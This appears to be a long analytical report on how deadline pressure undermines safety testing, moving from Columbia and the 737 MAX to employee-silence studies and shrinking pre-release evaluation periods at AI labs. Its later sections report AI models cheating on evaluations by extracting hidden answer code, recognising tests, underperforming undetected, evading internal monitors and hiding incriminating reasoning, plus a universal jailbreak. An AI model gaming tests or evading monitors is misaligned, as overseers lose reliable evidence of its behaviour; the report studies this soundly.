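Before the Columbia accident, NASA's leaders wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, which was more than a year away. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this date as an "artificial requirement" that had created intense schedule pressure. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA "on probation" after cost overruns, and people who doubted the date found their concerns "brushed aside", according to a passage from the board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003). Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

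While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers did not pursue them. The board found that the shuttle program had worried more about what the foam might do to the schedule for later flights than about what it might have done to Columbia. The deadline did harm by making bad news about foam unwelcome, rather than by leaving too little time to act, since Columbia was in orbit for 16 days.

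According to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003), the accident board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager had denied there was any schedule pressure and every worker had reported a lot of it. Because they were speaking after a disaster, managers had a motive to deny pressure and workers had a motive to blame it. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for a company to ask its testers about pressure directly and not rely on what their managers believe.

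The board's report compares Columbia with Challenger. In both cases, NASA had seen the problem many times and had grown used to it. According to SpaceRef, observers of the agency's return to flight thought many of its organizational problems had survived the reforms that followed Columbia.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated the flight-control software MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. A committee of the US House of Representatives published its findings in September 2020.

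Boeing had early signs that MCAS could be dangerous. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy commercial pressure, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots did need that training.

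Boeing left MCAS dependent on one sensor at a time and got permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, during the MAX's certification. It covered employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf and who, like an AI company's testers, were judging their own employer's product. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

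The survey is valuable because Boeing conducted it before the crashes could influence the answers. But it doesn't show that the employees who felt pressure approved anything they shouldn't have, and there is no comparable figure from an aircraft program that went well. If 39% was typical of the industry, it would do little to explain why this plane crashed.

A shortage of time was not the main problem with MCAS. The test pilot's result came more than four years before the plane was certified in March 2017, which left enough time to add a second sensor. But changes that drew attention to the system might have led regulators to require simulator training, and avoiding that training was one of the program's main goals. An extra six months of testing would not have changed that goal.

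### Hurried projects that nobody investigated

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney, 112 anesthesiologists reviewed case histories that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Accident investigators always know the outcome, and it's usually far worse than a single injury.

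Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but people break rules on ordinary days too. Rasmussen pointed out that people rarely follow written procedures to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, because the procedures don't anticipate everything that happens on the job.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with successful projects. Kuutila and colleagues describe a study of eight failed software projects, which found that overly aggressive delivery dates had played a part in six. The same review reports that 60–80% of all software projects run late. If tight dates are about that common among successful projects too, one would expect to find them in about six of eight failed projects even if they did no harm.

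Suppose an industry completes 1,000 projects, 700 of them hurried, and ten of the 1,000 end in disaster. If seven of the ten were hurried, hurry made no difference, since 1% of projects failed in both groups. If nine were hurried, a hurried project was almost four times as likely to fail (1.3% against 0.3%). In either case, an inquiry into any one of the disasters would probably find schedule pressure and produce much the same report.

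NASA was under pressure to fly the shuttle more often for years before Challenger, and 24 missions came home safely. O-rings were damaged on some of those flights, so the safe returns don't show that the pressure was harmless. But NASA could not have identified which launch to stop from the pressure alone, though it could have done so from the temperature.

AI companies release models often enough to make the missing comparison between rushed and unrushed evaluations themselves. Before the outcome of each release is known, they would need to record how rushed its evaluation was. They would also need to search equally hard for faults the evaluation missed, whether or not the release had visible problems.

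## Whether people under pressure speak up

Even a complete record of the faults testers reported would omit those they noticed but didn't report. Employees in many kinds of work stay quiet about problems, and when researchers ask why, they mostly talk about their reputation and relationships. Staff who work on AI ethics at technology companies do describe launch dates as an obstacle, but we can't tell from their interviews how much those dates keep people from speaking up.

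### From a doubt to a report

Suppose a tester reads a transcript containing a model's false statement that it ran a safety check. Before anyone with authority hears about it, she has to notice that the statement is false, judge that it is serious, expect somebody to listen, accept the consequences of raising it, and find the right person to tell. Fear of punishment mainly affects her willingness to accept the consequences. Urgency could affect every step, even in a team where nobody gets punished.

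A hurried tester is more likely to miss the claim, just as the radiologists missed more when they read scans at double speed. If she does notice it, she needs to rerun the test to see whether the model does this often, and without the rerun she may dismiss it as probably nothing. Her manager has been sending one-word replies all week, so she may reasonably doubt that he will listen. The person who would normally look into this may also be busy with the launch.

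Raising the same doubt gets harder as the launch date approaches. Two months before launch, a team member can raise a doubt about a transcript as a simple question. If she raises it on the last day, she is asking for a delay, and everyone on the team will know who asked.

Small losses at each step of raising a concern add up. If there are five steps and a team member has a 90% chance of getting past each one, given that she has passed the earlier ones, the concern reaches someone who can act 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If urgency cuts each chance to 80%, that falls to 33%, even though a manager who looked at any one step would find nothing badly wrong with it.

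### The reasons people give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

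| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
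| Poor relationship with a supervisor | 20% |

Lack of time is not on the list, but that is only weak evidence against the idea that haste is a major cause of silence. Milliken and colleagues asked only about concerns that people already had, so their method could not detect problems that someone was too rushed to notice or take seriously. They also didn't ask about deadlines, so an employee who kept quiet the day before a launch because she didn't want to look like a complainer would appear in the table under negative labels.

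Most of the people who felt able to raise only some issues could talk about a specific task or project but not about wider problems in the organization. By analogy, a tester might report a broken test but not say that the whole round of testing was too short. One man at a nonprofit told the researchers that staff generally said nothing to the project directors when the research process had gaps.

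Of the 34 people who had kept silent, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If five people know about a problem and each independently has a 30% chance of speaking up, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. But if all five have watched the same boss react badly to the same colleague, they will tend to speak up or stay silent together, and the chance could be much closer to 30%. An urgency norm is shared by definition, so it could make having many witnesses less of a safeguard.

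### Unspoken rules

People can also keep quiet without feeling afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They found in interviews at a large corporation that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company, then used surveys to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they identified five beliefs and found that people sometimes stayed silent because speaking felt out of place.

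One of the five rules is that a person needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem. The rule looks sensible and keeps meetings short, but in a hurried evaluation, people who followed it would stay silent when the evidence was thin because nobody had time to collect more. A tester with one strange transcript, for example, has neither solid data nor a solution, but she has a reason to look for them and would need to tell someone that.

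Surveys can show that people who hold such beliefs speak up less, but not that the beliefs cause their silence. Someone who has stayed silent for years may adopt the belief later to justify it.

The number of concerns people raise doesn't show how many they withhold. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* describes a meta-analysis of 162 papers, followed by a six-month panel study, which treated voice and silence as separate behaviors with different causes. An engineer can send her manager ten suggestions a week and still withhold a concern that would delay the release. A busy launch might increase both voice and silence, since people have more to comment on and more to lose.

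### Keeping quiet to save time

Leslie Perlow's study of the lecture-notes start-up Versity gives the most direct description of silence under deadlines. People there told her about disagreements they kept from each other. The founders increasingly doubted their chief executive's reasons for wanting to sell the company, and he never fully expressed his own doubts about its core business. According to the Harvard Gazette, Perlow watched people keep their thoughts to themselves as deadlines approached, because speaking up threatened to slow the business down. They wanted to finish the work quickly and protect relationships they valued. She noticed the pattern only when she reviewed her notes. It had begun with small matters, such as an early employee's performance.

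Perlow, in *When You Say Yes But Mean No*, argues that silence of this kind can make work take longer. That would create a loop, and she returned to how silence leads to more silence in a 2009 paper with Nelson Repenning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has ten disagreements a week and each takes an hour to talk through. Each discussion the team skips causes an average of two hours of rework the following week. The team is five hours behind, so it skips five discussions and catches up. The next week it has ten hours of rework and has to skip all ten discussions to stay on schedule. The week after that it has 20 hours of rework, which is more than it can make up by skipping discussions.

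The loop depends entirely on how long the rework takes. If avoiding a disagreement adds only half an hour of work later, keeping quiet saves time, and many disagreements at work are probably like that. People can't easily tell in advance which ones will lead to much more rework. Perlow also interviewed people in other businesses and found silence there too, including in slower organizations, which suggests that deadlines are only one of its causes.

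A boss can also start the process. The Systems Thinker's *Breaking the Organizational Code of Silence*, which discusses Perlow's work with Stephanie Williams, mentions superiors who stifle an employee's criticism to finish a project sooner.

### Ethics staff and launch dates

The research closest to the situation in AI labs is on people whose job is to raise problems with AI products. Most of them worked on issues such as fairness and privacy, and few if any tested for the dangerous abilities that labs now look for, but their work conflicted with the schedule in a similar way.

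*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees found product teams friendly. One woman, identified as Sam, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." This is good evidence that a schedule can block a concern without anyone punishing the person who raised it. But Sam also said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky, because the process had no place for it.

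Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fix, and senior leaders set the launch dates. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if that meant interfering with a launch. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said he had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to slow down, as it was on the engineers before the Challenger launch.

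Timing made a large difference to how teams received ethics workers. The workers described good experiences when teams consulted them during product design, but teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before launch. They had no more formal power early on than they did later, so their lack of power can't fully explain the difference. Haste could explain it, but so could the fact that a finished model is harder to change than a plan, which would be true even without a launch date.

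Finding a problem late can put severe strain on the person who finds it. "Dave," who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who would spot a problem close to launch and have to tell a team to call off the launch. He saw nothing that would protect him if he did.

Some obstacles had little to do with fear or haste. The intern had three bosses in three months, so finding the right person to tell would have been difficult. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Academics had repeatedly criticized one director's company for racial bias in its algorithms. When asked whether he had ever noticed an ethical problem near a launch, he said that such issues rarely surfaced because the company was well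 managed.

Ethics work is also easy to squeeze out when it isn't anyone's official job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official roles, and 14 worked on it alone. A volunteer with a deadline in her main job will presumably drop the unofficial work first. The researchers found that organizations most commonly acted only when outsiders, such as the press or regulators, pushed them. Most large AI labs now employ people to test for safety, so this work should be harder to squeeze out there than it was in 2019.

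### Engineers who refuse

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and, if so, what they had done. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Few interviewees had worked for large technology companies. The participants volunteered, so the results can't show how common any experience is.

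An engineer working on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Haste does not always reduce speaking up, because it also creates problems worth reporting. A company could therefore see more complaints during a launch even if its staff had become less willing to make them.

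Another engineer got two different responses to his concerns. He pointed out an error in a simulation of construction cranes soon after several high-profile crane accidents, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. When he warned a client that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, she said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him. He quit. His character presumably didn't change much between the two cases, but fixing the crane error served a goal everyone already shared, while the insurance warning challenged what a customer had asked for.

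Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they conflicted with an organization's established goals. A tester's bug report may therefore be resolved easily unless fixing the bug would delay the launch.

Money was a recurring obstacle. People found it easier to act if they had savings, had no dependents, or had parents who could help, and one man had just received a life insurance payment after his father's death. Another interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the United States to a job, often have very little time to find a new job if they leave. A threat of dismissal is much worse for them than for a colleague with citizenship and a year's savings.

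Culture had less predictable effects. Several people found it harder to speak up in a hostile or authoritarian workplace, but others said that a friendly boss made it harder. One researcher found it easier to disagree with his manager because they worked remotely and he cared less about the manager's opinion. He was worried that a facial recognition system would enable surveillance, and he persuaded his managers to switch to a less intrusive task by arguing that the team, which was short of staff, didn't have the resources for the original one. A tight schedule can help someone raise a concern if the safer option is also quicker, but that is rarely true of a request for more tests.

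Some engineers neither spoke up nor did what they were asked. One deliberately wrote poor software to evade spam filters, and another pretended to finish a task. If testers responded this way to a launch they disliked, their managers would receive a lower-quality evaluation without knowing it.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret does not always mean that a developer stayed silent, though, because she may have noticed the problem too late.

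### Surveys of AI lab staff

Staff at AI labs worry about safety, but there is little systematic information on what they do with those worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in September that recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, had alarmed many researchers inside the labs. Neither account shows how often people raised a concern with their managers or decided not to.

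AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. It developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report.

People who have had a bad experience may be more likely to answer such a survey, and fear of being identified may deter others. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The survey could still show which barriers lab staff consider most important, but it would show little about haste unless it covered when a concern arose and how close the next launch was.

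### Is it haste or power?

The main rival explanation, named in the title of Widder and colleagues' paper, is that people keep quiet because others control their pay, visas and careers, and that a longer schedule would not change this. This explanation has experimental support. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked silence to a feeling of powerlessness. The surveys show only a correlation, but the experiment is stronger evidence, and research on whether haste keeps people quiet would need experiments too.

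Confidentiality terms are part of the same explanation, and they clearly affect what outsiders can learn. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. AIWI tells insiders that their options depend partly on what they have signed.

Confidentiality agreements and haste should lead to different kinds of silence. An agreement not to talk to journalists doesn't normally stop an engineer from telling her manager about an odd transcript, so it is a poor explanation for silence within a team. Haste can't explain why someone says nothing in public for years after leaving a company, because she no longer has a launch date to meet.

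The effect of power is harder to separate from the effect of haste, because the two probably interact. Suppose engineers with secure positions report 80% of their concerns in a quiet week and 70% in a launch week, while engineers on temporary visas report 60% and 20%. Reporting falls in both groups during launch weeks, but the drop in percentage points is four times as large among the engineers with the most to lose if they are fired. That drop couldn't be attributed to haste or power alone.

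A company could measure the effect of haste by comparing how often the same people raise concerns in quiet weeks and in launch weeks. A tester's visa, savings and contract rarely change from month to month, so they couldn't explain a difference. The comparison would be more convincing if the launch date had moved for an outside reason, such as a late chip delivery, rather than because people were already worried about the model. The company could estimate the effect of power by checking whether engineers raise more concerns after they gain permanent residence while their workload stays the same.

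The company would also need to know how many faults there were to report. If testers agreed in advance that it would happen at some point, the company could plant a few known faults in test results and then ask each tester privately what she had seen. If testers miss more of the planted faults in launch weeks, they need more time to look. If they see as many but report fewer, more time alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

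## How much time AI labs give to safety testing

Testers are more likely to notice a fault if they have more time with the model. AI companies rarely publish how long their own staff get, so outsiders have to rely on anonymous employees and on outside evaluators, who have usually had between three days and three weeks with recent models. GPT-4 was reportedly tested for six months. Testing periods have shrunk since then, but their length is only a rough guide to the quality of the testing.

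### Six months, one week and a few days

Eight anonymous sources, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, spoke to the *Financial Times* for a report in April 2025. According to TechBriefly's summary of the report, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. They had just days to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

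Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." That could be true even of a very short test, if testers find nearly all the faults in the first few days. Checking it would require a record of how many faults they find each week, which AI companies don't normally publish.

OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, between those two models. Anonymous members of its safety team told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the tests into one week to meet the launch date, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024). The Safety Advisory Group also learned that it would have only limited time to analyze the results. Futurism reports that another anonymous source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether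 the model was safe to launch. The party shows that people expected the model to pass. They may have had good reasons, but testers would probably be reluctant to report a problem that could delay a launch their colleagues already planned to celebrate.

A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said the team had rehearsed the tests and had enough time to complete them, but called the approach "not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features while it continued its safety work.

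OpenAI's own documents describe much more than a week of testing for GPT-4o. The blogger miclchen collected published testing dates with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. According to GPT-4o's system card, outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and kept testing until late June. Both accounts could be correct if outsiders spent ten weeks on unfinished versions while OpenAI's staff had one week for the formal tests that informed the release.

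### What companies and evaluators have published

In the table, "company" means the developer published the figure, sometimes by including an evaluator's statement in its system card. METR is the nonprofit evaluator mentioned earlier, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Most of the dates come from miclchen's collection.

| Model | Who tested it | Time | Kind of source |
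|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Staff and outside testers | 6 months | Anonymous |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's safety team | 1 week | Anonymous |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | Evaluator |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Company |
| o3 (April 2025) | Unnamed testers | Days | Anonymous |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Company; evaluator |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluator |
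| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluator |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Company |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Company |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Company |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | None | Anonymous |

Testing periods fell sharply after GPT-4, but they have not fallen steadily since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then dropped to two. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days, then to none. These figures cover only disclosed cases, and the undisclosed ones may have been longer or shorter.

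The o3 rows show that reported testing time depends heavily on who is asked. METR had at least two weeks with the model, while other testers said they had only days. The two groups may have been testing different versions or looking for different risks.

Testers may also spend only part of their access period testing. The US government's testing center had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red teaming. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which is about that long.

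The entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, as reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic may have kept the model from the UK institute for reasons unrelated to hurry. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside tests of that kind.

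In July 2026, several unnamed testers told Axios that they were getting much less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Axios did not report how many testers it had asked or which companies they meant, but the complaint fits the shorter periods in the table.

Late documentation is a less direct sign of hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the card was still missing a week later. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research product weeks late. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on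 AI, inferred that companies were releasing models too quickly. The companies did release models before documenting them, but a company can finish its tests on time and write them up slowly, so a late card is weak evidence that the tests were rushed. The delay did mean that nobody outside Google could check its statement about testing when people began using the model.

### What a longer test can find

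Suppose a model has a fault that testers would take 60 days to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day they haven't found it yet. The chance of finding it within T days is then

1 − exp(−T/60)

That gives 5% for three days, 11% for a week, 30% for three weeks and 95% for 180 days.

A week of testing that doesn't find the fault is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. If testers initially think there is a 30% chance of such a fault, a week of finding nothing lowers that to 28%, while 180 days of finding nothing lowers it to 2%. A short test can justify delaying a release if it finds a fault, but it does little to justify going ahead if it finds none.

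The 60 days in this example match the two months that GPT-4's testers reportedly needed, but one wait is weak evidence of the average. Under the same assumptions, the true average could be anywhere from 16 days to more than six years. The formula is also wrong in several ways, most of which make short tests look worse than they are.

Some faults are much easier to find than others. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single method of getting around the safeguards on many kinds of request. Suppose half of a model's faults take two days to find on average and the other half take 118, so that the overall average is still 60. A week of testing then finds 51% of the faults instead of 11%, but this includes 97% of the easy faults and only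 6% of the hard ones. A team that judges its schedule by how many faults it catches could therefore be very satisfied with a week of testing.

Automation can also make up for lost days. If automated tests find a fault ten times as fast, the chance of finding it within a week rises from 11% to 69%. To match the original 180 days, a week of testing would have to find faults about 26 times as fast. Such speedups are plausible for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an audit in which twenty AI agents at a time searched for misbehavior. A model read their findings and chose twenty new directions for the next batch. Anthropic repeated this about fifty times, for a total of roughly a thousand investigations.

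When a company shortens testing, it therefore matters whether it also adds machines and people. The *Financial Times*' sources said OpenAI had cut both the time and the resources for testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). If they were right, automation had not made up for the cuts by April 2025, at least in the testers' view.

Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 100,000 queries, and the company wrote that the audit was bound to miss some very rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million comparable queries, an audit of that size has about a 10% chance of eliciting it. After release, at 50 million such queries a day, the model would do it about 50 times a day.

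Other faults never appear in a particular test, however long it runs. If 30% of faults are like this, the chance of finding a given fault in the 60-day example is 67% after 180 days and can never exceed 70%. This can happen when a test becomes too easy. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so running them for another month would have taught Anthropic almost nothing about the limits of its abilities.

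Harder tests can be expensive for reasons that a longer schedule would not change. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking test that requires models to find serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

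### What outside evaluators can do with their days

The best-documented case of an evaluator running out of time involves Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. In preliminary tests, it found no extreme misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it would learn little without designing new experiments, which would take significant time. Anthropic still launched the model on February 5 and published Apollo's explanation, including its warning that the testing was not evidence for or against the model.

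The UK institute reached conclusions about the same model in three working days. In its tests, it found no attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research. It also listed reasons for caution, only some of which were about time. It tried a limited number of scenarios, and could have tried more with another month. But the model could also tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time, and another month of similar scenarios would not have changed that.

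Evaluators with the same number of days can also do very different amounts of work. Axios reports that researchers often share one connection to the model, with capped usage. If five teams share it equally for five days, each can run only as many tests as one team could run alone in a day.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". On this view, an evaluator who demands two more weeks risks being refused access next time. Chan spoke on the record, but he had already left METR and had less to lose than people still negotiating for access.

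METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good access doesn't guarantee a clear result. OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and test a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the answer.

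The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Running the same tasks for another month would have reduced the statistical uncertainty around each figure, but METR still wouldn't have known which to believe. Time spent rebuilding the tasks so that the model couldn't cheat might have helped much more.

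Information from the developer can also help evaluators more than extra days of testing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), access to GPT-5's reasoning helped rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

Safeguards can also hinder evaluators. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because its filters blocked some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model. After the UK institute found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not check this properly. Lack of time may not have been the reason,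 but if a testing period ends when someone finds a fault, there is no time left to test the fix.

Companies sometimes report testing effort in total hours, which doesn't show how long the testing lasted. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and other organizations spent thousands of hours red teaming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Fifty people working 40 hours a week would reach 2,000 hours in one week, while five people would need ten weeks, which would give them more time to follow up a strange result from the first week.

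### Unfinished versions and old results

A company can start testing before the model is finished. In the 60-day example, a team that spends 30 days on an earlier version and seven on the final one has a 46% chance of finding a fault that both versions share. But if the last round of training introduced the fault, the earlier testing can't find it, so the chance is still 11%. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI often tested earlier versions instead of the final models.

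To test for dangerous abilities, Anthropic evaluated several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safety training, and counted the highest score that any version reached. This sensibly guards against underestimating the model if the final version does badly on a test. The method works less well for behavior, because a model that was honest early in training could later learn to deceive, and the earlier results would not reveal it. The UK institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, but it later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model, which takes much less work than repeating the whole evaluation.

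Some evaluators want to test during training for a different reason. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that a clever model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's testing, supports his argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since begun placing evaluators inside the company, on terms that look much more restrictive than it had promised.

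OpenAI also ran an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that had to finish before staff could use the model internally. An earlier check like this could ease the pressure of the launch date, although researchers waiting for a new model may be as impatient as customers.

Reusing old results saves even more time. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks that people had found in earlier rounds of testing. This catches old weaknesses that have come back, but it can't reveal new ones. Most of the safety evidence for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs GPT-5.5 with extra computing power, came from tests of the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to the blog 4o4-ai. OpenAI ran separate tests where it thought the extra computing power could matter. This approach is reasonable if the company correctly predicts where it matters, but a team in a hurry has a motive to assume that it doesn't.

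### Using a model to repair its own tests

When time is short, engineers increasingly ask AI models for help, sometimes including the model they are testing. In a part of the Opus 4.6 system card about "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that staff working under such pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and fix problems. Few companies have published such a direct statement that a schedule affected how they tested a model.

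Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with the tests meant to expose it. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals and it had found no evidence of any. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence for it came through software the model had helped to repair. But the UK institute ran its own tests, and a version of the older Opus 4.5 carried out and scored Anthropic's main behavioral audit.

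Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger problem than sabotage. Anthropic warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as schedules stay tight. For example, a model might fix a crash in a test by skipping the cases that caused it, and those may be the ones most likely to show a fault. An engineer with a free afternoon might notice, but if the launch were the next morning, she would probably accept the fix without looking further.

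Anthropic later found errors in some of its published results for Opus 4.6. In the month after the launch, better software for detecting cheating found several answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The corrections were tiny, such as a drop from 83.97% to 83.73% on a test of web research, and they concerned the model's abilities, not its safety. Nothing suggests that the model caused the errors, but they show that a team can miss problems before a launch and find them a few weeks later with a better tool.

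Anthropic's case for trusting Opus 4.6 looks less secure as a general policy after OpenAI's later findings about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked. Astra was also less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a less reliable way to catch it.

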